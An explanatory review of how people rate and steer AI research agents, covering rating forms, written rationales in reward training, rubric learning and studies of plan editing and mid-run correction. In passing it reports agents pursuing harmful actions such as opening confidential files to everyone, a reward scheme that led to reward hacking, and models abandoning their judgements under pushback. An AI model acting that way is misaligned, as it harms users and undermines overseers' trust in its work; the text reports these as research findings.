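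A link in a rating interface should open the exact table, passage or line of output behind a claim, because an error can go unnoticed even when the evidence is somewhere in the files. In a similar test on another system, Kosmos, a report claimed that 58.7% of the data had a certain kind of measurement when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught the error, because the relevant summary just pointed to another file.

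These auditors were models, but Queen and colleagues also ran a small study with eight human reviewers. Each had an hour to find the 36 errors that the team had inserted into a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and could not use AI. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code | Records and audit agent added |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
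| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The difference is large, but the study can't show how much of it came from the records and how much from the audit agent, because no group had the records without the agent. Even the reviewers who had both each found only about a tenth of the inserted errors.

A claim can also match its record and still be wrong. In one of the system's genetics studies, the agent treated genes as members of the same family because their names began with the same letters. The report could have described this analysis accurately, with every link working. The interface should therefore ask raters separately whether the record supports a claim and whether the analysis was sound.

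### A form for the migraine run

Some evidence supports asking about the plan and its execution separately. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 computer tasks designed to elicit harmful or pointless actions, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone access to them. An LLM judge assessed separately whether each agent set out to take the undesirable action and whether it completed that action. On average, the agents set out to do so in 80.8% of tasks and completed the action in 41.3%.

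Llama 3.2, a small model, had the lowest completion rate of the nine models, at 17.7%, but set out to do the undesirable thing in 88.8% of tasks. Its completion rate was low mostly because it failed at what it attempted, so measuring only completion would have made it look like the safest model.

The form below applies the same separation to a research run, with the gabapentin run from the first section as the example. In that run, the agent searched only journals and reached the right conclusion by accident, because it misread the published trial's positive result as negative.

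| What the rater sees | Question | Possible answers | Answer for this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the plan | Could this plan settle the question if the agent carried it out perfectly? | Yes, no, can't tell | No |
| | Where might there be evidence against the drug, and would the agent look there? | A source, then yes or no | Trial registers: no |
| | Which step is the agent most likely to get wrong? | A step | Reading the results table |
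| One step and its result, with later steps hidden | Was this a sensible step, given what the agent knew? | Yes, no, can't tell | Journal search: yes. Reading the table: yes |
| | Did the agent carry it out correctly? | Yes, no, can't tell | Journal search: yes. Reading the table: no |
| The rest of the run | Did the agent improve its plan as it went? | Yes, no, made it worse | No |
| | Did it repair the mistake before writing the report? | Yes, no, can't tell | No |
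| The report, with links to the record | Does the source support this claim? | Yes, no, no source found | "The trial found no benefit": no |
| Two reports and nothing else | Which report would you rather rely on? | A, B, tie, both bad | This one |

A different person should answer the last question, because someone who has just watched the agent misread a table can't judge the report as an ordinary reader would. An expert who knew that gabapentin had failed in trials could reasonably prefer this report to one that recommended the drug, but the other answers show that the agent needs to search registers and read tables more carefully.

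The rater also needs a line to give the reason for each "no". Raters won't have time to answer two questions about every step of a long run. Wang and colleagues found that errors in research runs cluster where the agent chooses between candidate answers or writes up its conclusion, so raters could judge all of those steps and a random sample of the searches.

Nobody has tested this form, so the order of the screens, the hidden steps and the use of a separate person for the reports are supported only by argument. A developer could test it by having two people complete it for the same 30 runs, some with planted errors. The developer could then rewrite any question on which the two people agree little better than chance or miss most of the errors.

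## What do written reasons add to a rating?

The form for the migraine run asks raters to explain each "no". Developers can use a written reason, or rationale, to check whether a rating is right, find out why two raters disagree, train models that write critiques, and write rubrics. Most of the experiments concern training and use chatbot answers rather than research runs.

### One low score, two corrections

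Suppose two raters each give a migraine report 2 out of 5. One writes that the search missed the trial registers, and the other that the agent misread a results table. A reward model trained only on the scores learns the same thing from both, which is to score reports like this one lower. The reasons call for different corrections:

| Reason | What to check | How to correct the run | What to train |
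|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the trial registers | The list of searches | Search the registers and add any new trials to the analysis | Planning where to look for evidence |
| The agent misread the table | The table and the agent's notes on it | Reread the table and revise the conclusion | Reading tables accurately |

The two raters gave the gabapentin run the same score but found different faults. Both may be right, since the run had both faults. Their scores alone look like perfect agreement, even though each rater missed the fault the other found.

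### Checking ratings and settling disagreements

A written reason lets a developer check a score without rating the run again. If the rater writes that the agent mistook the placebo column for the drug column at step 31, anyone can open step 31 and check.

In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues required a reason with every label. Raters had to support each reason with evidence from the original record, not from the summaries they used to navigate it. When raters disagreed, two experts checked the raters' reasons against the record. A final check removed 60 of 1,200 runs because the labels were invalid or poorly supported, or because the case remained ambiguous. The procedure seems sensible, but nobody measured how well the experts would have done without the reasons.

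Written reasons also show whether raters disagree about the facts or about the standards. If one rater thinks a column shows the placebo group and another thinks it shows the drug group, a third person can check the table. But when one approves a report because every claim has a source and the other rejects it because the agent never looked for unpublished trials, they agree on the facts but apply different standards. A clearer instruction would then help more than a third vote. In Si and colleagues' study, the reviewers' comments revealed a similar difference in standards between ratings made before the research and ratings made after it.

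Such differences may be common. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which raters' preferences differed on over 30% of examples because of systematic factors, not random noise.

In Counsel, Pisupati and colleagues made written comments optional and didn't control their quality, but their raters marked the flags where an LLM judge had found a real error and explained it badly. A developer who kept only the location of each flag would count these flags as successes, and could fix the wrong thing if they acted on the judge's explanation.

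### Reasons written by models

An early experiment with rationales in preference training used no human reasons at all. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, told a language model which of two answers had won and asked it to explain why. They then added these explanations to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The new loss for each pair is

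$$L = -\left[\ln \sigma(m) + \gamma \ln \pi(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)\right]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the winning answer $y_w$ and away from the losing answer $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The second term rewards the model for giving a high probability $\pi$ to the written reason $r$, given the request $x$ and the result of the comparison. $\gamma$ sets how much the reason counts.

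On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 preference pairs to beat the starting model in 60% of comparisons. DPO with written reasons needed about 3,000 and eventually won more than 66%. Its answers were also much shorter, averaging 364 instead of 2,021 on the length measure used. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so they don't directly show what people would prefer.

Just and colleagues found that the quality of the reasons mattered. A model trained on reasons shuffled between examples won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10% and lost 87%. But they didn't compare either of these models with ordinary DPO, which uses no written reasons, so the results don't show whether bad reasons are worse than none.

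These gains don't establish the value of human reasons. The model that wrote the explanations had no information about the rater except which answer had won. If a rater rejected a migraine report because of a misread table, the model could have written that the report was too long. Its explanations can help training by adding information the model already has, but they can't recover what the rater noticed and didn't write down.

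### Reasons written by people

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of human reasons in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained reward models that write a critique of two responses and then choose the better one. Developers usually reward such a model whenever it chooses the response that people preferred. A guess between two responses is right half the time, so this method also rewards bad critiques.

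For the three models with reported figures, 26% to 44% of correct choices came with a critique that didn't match the human one. This probably overstates the share of bad critiques, because a model can find a real fault that the person didn't mention.

The human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences between chatbot responses. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract the main points from the human critique and the trained model's critique, leaving out minor complaints. They measured the overlap with F1, treating the human's points as the ones the model should find. For correctly formatted responses, the reward is

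$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the bonus for a good critique.

For example, suppose a person rejects a migraine report because the agent searched only journals and misread a table. A model that rejects the same report and mentions only the misread table has an F1 of 0.67, so it gets the bonus. If it also makes an unrelated complaint about old sources, its F1 falls to 0.5 and it gets no bonus. Measuring only the share of the human's points that the model found would not penalise the extra complaint, and in practice it tended to cause reward hacking.

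The full training set had 164,000 preference pairs, but only those from HelpSteer3 came with human critiques. For the others, a second model learned from HelpSteer3 to predict the bonus. In a separate test, giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than ignoring the critiques, which Wang and colleagues attribute to inconsistent rewards. The second model also had to keep learning during training, because its predictions got worse as the critiques changed.

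The table compares two 7-billion-parameter reward models, one trained with the critique bonus and one without.

| Test | Preferences only | Preferences and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting preferences, average of seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Picking the best of eight maths answers | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| Picking the best of eight programs | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Revising programs with the help of its critiques | 82.3% | 87.2% |

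The model trained with critiques has a published average of 64.8% on the seven benchmarks, but its individual scores average 63.4%. The gain is therefore 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2, which is small but appears on all seven benchmarks.

On the programming task, the model that wrote the programs scored 77.1% without any selection, so selecting programs with the reward model trained only on preferences made the results slightly worse. Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with each reward model. On average across four LLM judges, the chatbot trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

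This is good evidence that human critiques can improve on bare preferences, but it doesn't prove that a person has to write them, because no reward model in the comparison learned from machine-written critiques in the same way. A smaller test suggests that the human critiques contained something the models lacked. On 49 labelled examples, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time without the human critique, and 86% of the time when it compared the main points of the critique with those of the human one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 73% and 92%. These gaps overstate how much the human critiques helped if the people who labelled the examples relied on those critiques themselves.

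*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a reward model to write critiques failed when it started from an ordinary language model, and the team switched to one that already reasoned before responding.

All of these results concern finished answers. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) proposes a method closer to the setting of research agents. A user compares short stretches of an agent's simulated behaviour and can give several safety reasons for a choice. The method uses these reasons to adjust the preference label that trains the reward model. For a research agent, the user could compare two ways of searching for trials and name a missing source as a reason.

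People may also like a critique that an agent can't use. In the human evaluation for *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), people liked one baseline method's critiques more than those of two others, but all three led to revisions of similar quality. A developer could test whether a reason is useful by giving it to the agent and seeing whether the agent repairs the run.

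### From reasons to rubrics

A developer who reads a few hundred reasons will probably see the same complaints repeatedly. If raters often write that an agent missed unpublished trials, "searches trial registers" can become a rubric item, and an LLM judge can apply it to runs that have no written reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) proposes a related method that learns the main evaluation points from a small set of human critiques and uses them to supervise a reward model on a larger set of preferences without critiques. Goel and colleagues' rubrics came from finished papers, but rubrics built from raters' reasons can include faults that raters found in the agent's own work. They will still omit any fault that raters tend to miss.

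Experts' own writing can also supply a rubric without anyone explaining what is good about it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used this approach to train a model to write sections of research papers. The training has four steps:

1. Remove a section, such as the introduction, from a well-written paper and have a model write a replacement.
2. Have a language model write a rubric for that section, and have a judge score the expert's version and the replacement.
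3. Show another model the cases where the replacement scored too well, and have it revise the instructions for writing rubrics.
4. Train the writing model on scores from the new rubrics, then look for faults that remain and repeat.

Ordinary LLM grading would have taught the model the wrong thing. When LLM judges directly compared the expert's version with the machine's, they preferred the machine's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models. With ordinary machine-written rubrics, they preferred the machine's version every time. Those rubrics listed facts from the whole paper, so they rewarded introductions that covered as much as possible and penalised experts for leaving things out.

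The revised rubrics rewarded including only what belongs in the section. On papers held back for checking, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the machine's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on two successive sets of these rubrics and kept a third for testing. Training raised the model's score on the third set from 8.4 to 9.6, on a scale where the expert text scores 10. The researchers also compared sections that the trained and untrained models wrote for the researchers' own papers. Without knowing which model had written which section, they preferred the trained model's by 16 to 2. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the method, but the margin was large. A single round of the same training worked less well for Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0.

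The method assumes that the expert's version is better and has a model infer why. The model was instructed to avoid superficial signs, but it could still pick up on habits that merely distinguish people from machines. The rubrics also measure how well a section is written, not whether the research behind it is sound, so an agent that misread the migraine table could learn to present its mistake more clearly.

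### Does the reason explain the choice?

People often give inaccurate reasons for their choices. Wu recounts an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They described differences between the stockings instead.

Wu tested whether something similar happens when people rate AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. Four times per person, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they had to explain why they chose it. In 91% of these trials the person didn't object, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. The reasons they wrote were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

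In one case, a participant preferred an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it claimed that Lucifer is a planet.

This shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence that the rater had a good reason when choosing. But the conditions made swaps hard to notice. The answers were unfamiliar, the page didn't show them side by side, and many choices may have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Some people who missed the swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. Someone who has spent half an hour on a research run might remember more, though nobody has tested this.

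How much this matters depends on what the developer wants the reason for. If a rater writes that the agent misread the table, and it did, the correction is useful even if the rater's real objection was to the report's style. In the Lucifer case, the written reason made the error easy to find, because a reader could check the claim the rater had praised. The problem is more serious for a developer who wants to know what raters value or why they disagree.

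Having to explain a choice may also change it. A rater might choose the report with more citations, despite sensing that its analysis is weak, because the citations are easier to defend. Wu cites studies in which people who received false feedback about their choices later shifted their preferences, including their voting intentions. Because the researchers misled participants, these studies don't show what happens when raters explain choices they actually made. To find out, a developer could ask a random half of raters for reasons and compare the two groups' choices. The developer could also record each rater's first choice before asking for a reason, to see whether the rater then changes it.

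Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. A study of LLM judges gives this limited support. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) built three judges to score short reports, each pairing a chart with a written insight, and compared the judges' rankings with those of four experts. The strictest judge had to match each part of the insight to evidence in the chart before scoring it. Its rankings were closest to the experts' on both datasets, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.65, against 0.40 to 0.55 for the other two. However, it also used more demanding criteria, and the experts ranked only five reports per judge and dataset.

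Raters may also paste in a reason from a chatbot. Wu disabled copying and pasting and checked that each reason was long and varied enough, but a determined rater can retype a chatbot's text. A chatbot will usually supply a reason for whichever report the rater names, as the model in Just and colleagues' experiment did for whichever answer had won. Wu also told 13 models that the answer they had not chosen was much better and asked them to reconsider, and the typical model switched 91% of the time. If raters had to give a step number and the relevant line from the record, invented reasons would be easier to detect because someone could check whether the evidence supports them.

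### Where to ask for reasons

Suppose a one-sentence reason takes a minute to write. Adding one would double the time spent on a one-minute comparison of two short answers, but would add only 3% to the time spent on a research run that takes 35 minutes to read. Writing a reason for every step of a 40-step run would more than double that time, so it makes sense to ask for reasons mainly where raters mark a fault.

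Developers could save more effort by asking for reasons only where raters disagree. That would leave few steps to explain in AgentProcessBench, but in LongRCA Bench most pairs of raters disagreed about which step caused the failure. Raters who are asked later may also have forgotten the run, and would then have to reread it or make up a reason. They could avoid most of this problem by writing a short note at the time and a fuller explanation only if another rater disagrees.

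Reasons are also worth collecting on a random sample of ratings that agree. Otherwise nobody would notice when two raters gave the same report 2 out of 5 for different faults, or when both approved a report because it was well written.

Close comparisons deserve extra attention because wrong labels there do the most damage. When Wu trained reward models with 30% of the preference labels reversed, reversing the closest preferences nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing the clearest ones left most of it intact. The usual accuracy check may miss such errors. When Wu reversed a random 10% of labels, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer could use an existing reward model to find pairs with similar scores, then ask raters to explain their choices on those pairs first.

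## When in a research run does human feedback help most?

People can also give the agent written reasons while it is still working. If a researcher points out before the run that the planned search misses the trial registers, the agent only has to add one line to its plan, whereas after the report is finished it has to search the registers, read more tables and rewrite its conclusion. Early feedback therefore takes less work to act on, but people know least at that point and predict badly which plans will succeed. No study has settled when feedback helps research agents most. The available experiments suggest that it helps when a person supplies something specific that the agent lacks, and that editing a plan without doing so can make the plan worse.

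### Direction before the run

Li and colleagues' *Aligning Autoresearch* also describes AutoBenchmark, an experiment in which a research agent builds a test for other research agents. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, writes ten tasks, and several models (the solvers) attempt them. Low scores are good here, because a test that every model passes reveals little about what models can't do. But broken or impossible tasks also produce low scores, so LLM judges check each version for these faults. The agent then revises the hardest version that has passed every check, and the cycle repeats for ten rounds.

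In one of the tests, Rebuttal Bench, solvers judge whether an author's reply resolves the weakness a peer reviewer raised. In one run, a person told the agent in a single sentence what to test. In another, a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, such as public review threads. For comparison, the agent also chose and built a test with no direction. The table shows the solvers' scores out of 100 on the best version from each run.

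| Human direction before the run | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own test) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The agent never saw the results of Nemotron or Opus 5, so it can't have tailored the tasks to defeat them.

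Li and colleagues conclude that direction before the run has to be concrete. For the first three solvers, the sentence made little difference, while the specification lowered scores by 33 to 47 points compared with no direction. The results for Opus 5 fit this conclusion less well, because the sentence lowered its score by 14.9 points and the specification lowered it by another 17.2. On Graveyard Bench, which tests whether an agent avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed, Opus 5 scored 90.7 after one sentence and 84.4 after a specification. The sentence accounted for more than half of the total drop on that benchmark.

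For the migraine question, a one-sentence direction might be "include unpublished evidence". A specification would name the registers, give a method for identifying each trial's original primary outcome, and include the trial protocols. The agent could perhaps have decided to include unpublished evidence on its own, but it might never have found the protocols.

### Editing a plan that the agent wrote

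Correcting an agent's plan is a different task from writing a brief, and people's corrections can do harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, and wrote a plan before carrying it out one action at a time. One group could edit the plan, another could correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

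Three of the six plans were perfect and three were flawed. Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans, which put two currency trades into a step that allowed only one action. Even there, average quality rose only from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale. The perfect plans' average scores fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Any mistake would lower the average because a perfect score can't rise, but the edits also affected the results. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded for 89% to 95% of participants who couldn't edit the plan and for 75% to 82% of those who could.

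Participants mostly failed to notice which plans were flawed. After the planning stage, they said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. About 50% of answers were right in every group, and someone who trusted all six original plans would have scored exactly 50%. On the flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of answers were right, depending on the task and the group.

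These participants weren't specialists. A clinical researcher would be more likely to notice that a migraine plan omits the trial registers than an ordinary user is to notice that a step has an unnecessary action. Still, if an interface invites everyone to edit every plan, some people will make edits when they have nothing to correct.

Even a correct comment can fail if the agent applies it badly. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* using AMBIPOM, which displays a plan as a graph of linked steps. Users can comment on the whole plan, comment on selected steps, or edit the graph directly. The team made 1,150 faulty versions of 200 correct plans and gave a language model a comment explaining how to repair each one. For maths problems, they also ran the repaired plans and checked the answers.

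| Repair needed | Comment on the whole plan | Comment on selected steps | Same, with the rest of the plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Average of five kinds of repair | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

These figures leave out the repairs that didn't fit back into the plan.

Commenting on selected steps left the rest of the plan untouched. This helps when one step is badly worded, but a new step usually changes what later steps have to do. If a researcher adds a register search to the migraine plan, the agent also has to read the trials it finds there and combine them with those from journals. A model that revises only the search step can't make those changes. Comments about omissions, which are probably the most valuable ones for a research plan, should therefore apply to the whole plan.

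### Correcting a run in progress

Li and colleagues tested feedback during a run on SilentTrain Bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults that make a training program perform worse without producing an error message. The agent building the benchmark had a detailed specification and chosen sources from the start. Muse Spark still scored above 92 after five rounds, so the test was about as easy as the one the agent had built with no direction.

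The researchers then split the run into two branches. In one, the agent continued without human feedback. In the other, a person told the agent to give the solvers a job lasting several hours, to use complete files instead of excerpts, and to grade each repair by how the program behaved instead of using a fixed checker.

| After round 5 | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the three instructions | 64.2 | 54.2 | 48.8 |
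| Without them | 88.1 | 85.6 | 83.8 |

This comparison is cleaner than the one on Rebuttal Bench because the two branches share their first five rounds, their subject and their sources. It suggests that a person can restart a run that the agent can no longer improve by itself.

This feedback mostly changed the design of the tasks, though Li and colleagues call it feedback on execution. Telling an agent researching migraine, halfway through its run, to read full trial reports instead of abstracts would similarly revise its plan. A person could have written all three instructions into the original specification, but probably nobody knew yet what the agent would get wrong.

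In *Plan-Then-Execute*, some participants could correct execution in the narrower sense: they could approve each action, comment on it, or choose it themselves. This made a clear difference on one task, a trip to Japan, where the plan was right but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded for 3% to 6% of participants who had to accept its actions and for 22% to 23% of those who could correct them, so more than three quarters of the second group still ended with a wrong result.

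That task also shows why a good plan isn't enough. Across the study, about a third of the runs that started from a perfect plan still failed. In nearly all of these, the agent either got a detail of an action wrong, such as a date, or didn't produce a valid action.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning, but the evidence is thin. The gain in correct results was statistically significant only for the Japan trip. To isolate the effect of execution, they also left out the tasks where a participant's edits had made the plan worse. That removed likely failures only from the groups that could edit, so those groups look better in this analysis than they did in practice.

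### Can the two stages be ranked?

The detailed specification raised Muse Spark's score on Rebuttal Bench by 46.5 points, and the later instructions raised its score on SilentTrain Bench by 23.9. The experiment can't show that feedback before the run helps twice as much as feedback during it.

The two figures come from different tests, which differ in more than the stage. A detailed specification made Rebuttal Bench hard, but SilentTrain Bench stayed easy with one for at least five rounds. If Li and colleagues had compared the stages on SilentTrain Bench alone, the later instructions might well have done better.

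The 46.5-point difference also depends on a single autonomous run in which the agent chose its own subject, so some of it could come from the subject or from luck. The agent also received the specification and the chosen sources together. Neither was tested alone, so the review threads themselves might account for most of the difference.

Each test has only ten tasks, and each solver attempts each task once per round. If scores on individual tasks typically vary by 30 points around their average (an invented but plausible figure), the average of ten tasks has a standard error of 30/√10 ≈ 9.5 points, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 26 points between two averages. Muse Spark's gap of 23.9 points on SilentTrain Bench is within that range. Nemotron's gap of 35 points is outside it, and the agent never saw Nemotron's scores, so Nemotron's gap is better evidence that the instructions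 helped.

The quality of the harder tests is also uncertain. Muse Spark built the tests, attempted them and judged their quality, so faults that it can't recognise could explain some of the low scores. The judges did catch faults that weren't visible in the scores. For example, one version of Rebuttal Bench scored 47.4, the lowest in its run up to that point, but a judge decided that solvers couldn't feasibly do the tasks. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached 43.5 with a test that passed every check.

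A fair comparison would build the same test several times each with early direction only, later guidance only, both, and neither. *Plan-Then-Execute* uses this design for everyday tasks, though with many participants and one fixed set of plans. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| | Agent acts alone | Person can correct each action |
|---|---|---|
| Person can't edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
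| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. If they are real, the effect of editing the plan depends on whether the person can also correct the agent's actions. Editing the plan lowered success by 7 points when the agent then acted alone, and raised it by 3 points when the same person could correct its actions. People who can see the consequences of a bad edit have a chance to repair it, so it may be a mistake to treat the two stages as separate and ask which matters more.

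### Returning to the plan after seeing results

Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* couldn't change the plan once the agent had started, even to add a step they discovered was missing. One participant wrote that they would rather plan, test, observe and then return to planning.

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a document editor that lets researchers work this way. The agent proposes a plan as a list in the researcher's project document. The researcher can rewrite steps, assign them to the agent or themselves, run them one at a time, correct the results and then change the rest of the plan. The agent, built on GPT-4o, could search and summarise millions of papers but couldn't run code.

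Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in computer science and related fields each used Cocoa for one open question from their own projects and a chat interface to the same agent for another. They gave Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat, and none rated Cocoa lower than the chat. They found the two about equally easy to use. The median rating for how useful the results were was 3.5 for both, so the extra control didn't measurably improve the results. These are the participants' own opinions, and a blind comparison of the finished work might have come out differently.

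The recordings show where the extra control went:

| Share of the session | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's output | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Directing what the agent should do next | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Correcting output or doing steps themselves | 3.1% | 15.2% |

The difference in the middle row could be due to chance. Researchers who could easily correct an intermediate result did so, and spent less time just reading. They still accepted most of the plan, editing 28 of the 86 steps and adding 12.

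Some of these corrections came at a natural checkpoint. Two participants reviewed the agent's list of papers before letting it continue, and one explained that fixing the list later would mean rerunning all the following steps. Another participant reran a search to cover their preferred venues, then changed the later steps based on the results. In the migraine run, the equivalent checkpoint is the list of trials, since every later step depends on it.

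Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab they had assigned almost everything to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading key papers closely, running experiments and working out the main idea. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's central innovation, which they didn't trust the agent to handle. Seven volunteers are too few to establish a pattern, but their choices suggest that the best moments for human input depend on the project as well as the stage of the run.

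The comparison with a chat interface doesn't show which part of Cocoa helped. Feng and colleagues suggest testing versions with some features removed, such as one where users can edit the plan but can't run it step by step.

In the AMBIPOM user study, He and colleagues examined how people combine reviewing a plan with running it. They gave 13 people at an industrial research lab eight questions, each with a plan that could contain errors. Ten preferred to inspect and repair the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. Both groups then repeated a cycle of commenting broadly, making small edits by hand and running the plan again. The study is too small to show which order works better, and running a faulty plan early is reasonable only when a run takes little time and compute.

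For half the questions, participants also had AMBIPOM's advanced tools, which let them comment on selected steps and have the model merge or split steps. Commenting on selected steps reduced the number of exchanges, and having the model merge or split steps took less mental effort than doing it by hand. Yet participants produced slightly better plans with the basic tools. He et al. think the effort moved from writing changes to checking them, since someone still has to make sure a revised step fits the rest of the plan.

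Cocoa and *Collaborative Gym* (2026), a framework for building and evaluating agents that work with people, both treat the person as an active collaborator. In most chat assistants, the person only reviews a plan and asks for changes.

### How attention runs out

Every chance to intervene takes effort, and people may have little left by the time intervening matters most. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They were also less confident in the plans than participants who left everything to the agent. Those who could correct actions were also less confident in the execution, although their results were no worse overall. Lower confidence didn't help participants tell right results from wrong ones, as it might have if it had made them more alert to errors.

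AMBIPOM's users checked intermediate results closely at first, but as their sessions went on, they trusted the model's edits more and accepted outputs that merely looked plausible. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, which is short compared with supervising a long research run.

This is a problem for any system that asks for approval at every step. An agent researching migraine treatments might ask a specialist to approve thirty searches before it first interprets a result. By then the specialist may be clicking "approve" out of habit, just as the agent reaches the decisions where Wang and colleagues found most of the errors research agents make. If the agent asked for approval of only a sample of the searches, the specialist would have more attention left for the list of trials and the choice between conflicting results.

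### Judgement on call

A researcher can't be present for a loop that runs hundreds of experiments. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tried storing one researcher's judgement in advance and letting the agents consult it as they worked. Their store, called kkanbu, is a network of the researcher's views, values and ways of reasoning. When an agent asks a question in ordinary language, kkanbu retrieves the relevant part of the network and answers in the researcher's voice, with a confidence score.

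The agents studied how a simulated four-legged robot can learn to cross a field of obstacles, especially one more crowded than those it trained on. They consulted kkanbu only on questions of direction, such as what to search for, which experiment to run next and which result to examine more closely. Other agents wrote the code and ran the experiments.

An earlier version of the loop had drifted towards small refinements of whatever already scored best. To counter this, the new version also requires an agent to record, before each experiment, its prediction and what result would prove it wrong. No agent can change this record afterwards.

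Zhang and colleagues ran the whole loop twice, with and without kkanbu, across eleven lines of research. Both times, the agents disproved about three quarters of their own hypotheses and didn't drift. The best newly trained controller came from the loop without kkanbu. The stored judgement therefore didn't raise the top score from training, and the agents didn't need it to avoid chasing that score. Zhang and colleagues credit the fixed records and the strict division of roles with keeping the agents from chasing the score. That is plausible, but both loops had these features, so the only comparison without them is the earlier system.

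kkanbu changed where the agents looked. Only the loop that consulted it tried adjusting a trained controller while the robot was moving, without retraining it, and this produced the highest result on a controller with fixed weights. With kkanbu, lessons also carried over from one line of research to another, while the other loop kept having to rediscover them. In drug research, a specialist could record once that published trials may have changed their primary outcomes, and the agents could apply this to every drug.

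Some of this result is almost guaranteed, because agents that consult a researcher's preferences will explore more of what that researcher cares about. The study can't show whether another expert would consider those directions better. It also has only one run of each kind and one person's profile, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

A stored profile will also miss whatever its owner didn't think to include. The person who rescued SilentTrain Bench had seen five rounds of results before deciding what was wrong, and a profile written beforehand might not have contained the answer. Developers could combine the two approaches by using the profile for routine questions and interrupting the researcher when the confidence score is low. They would first need to check that the score falls when the agents run into something new.
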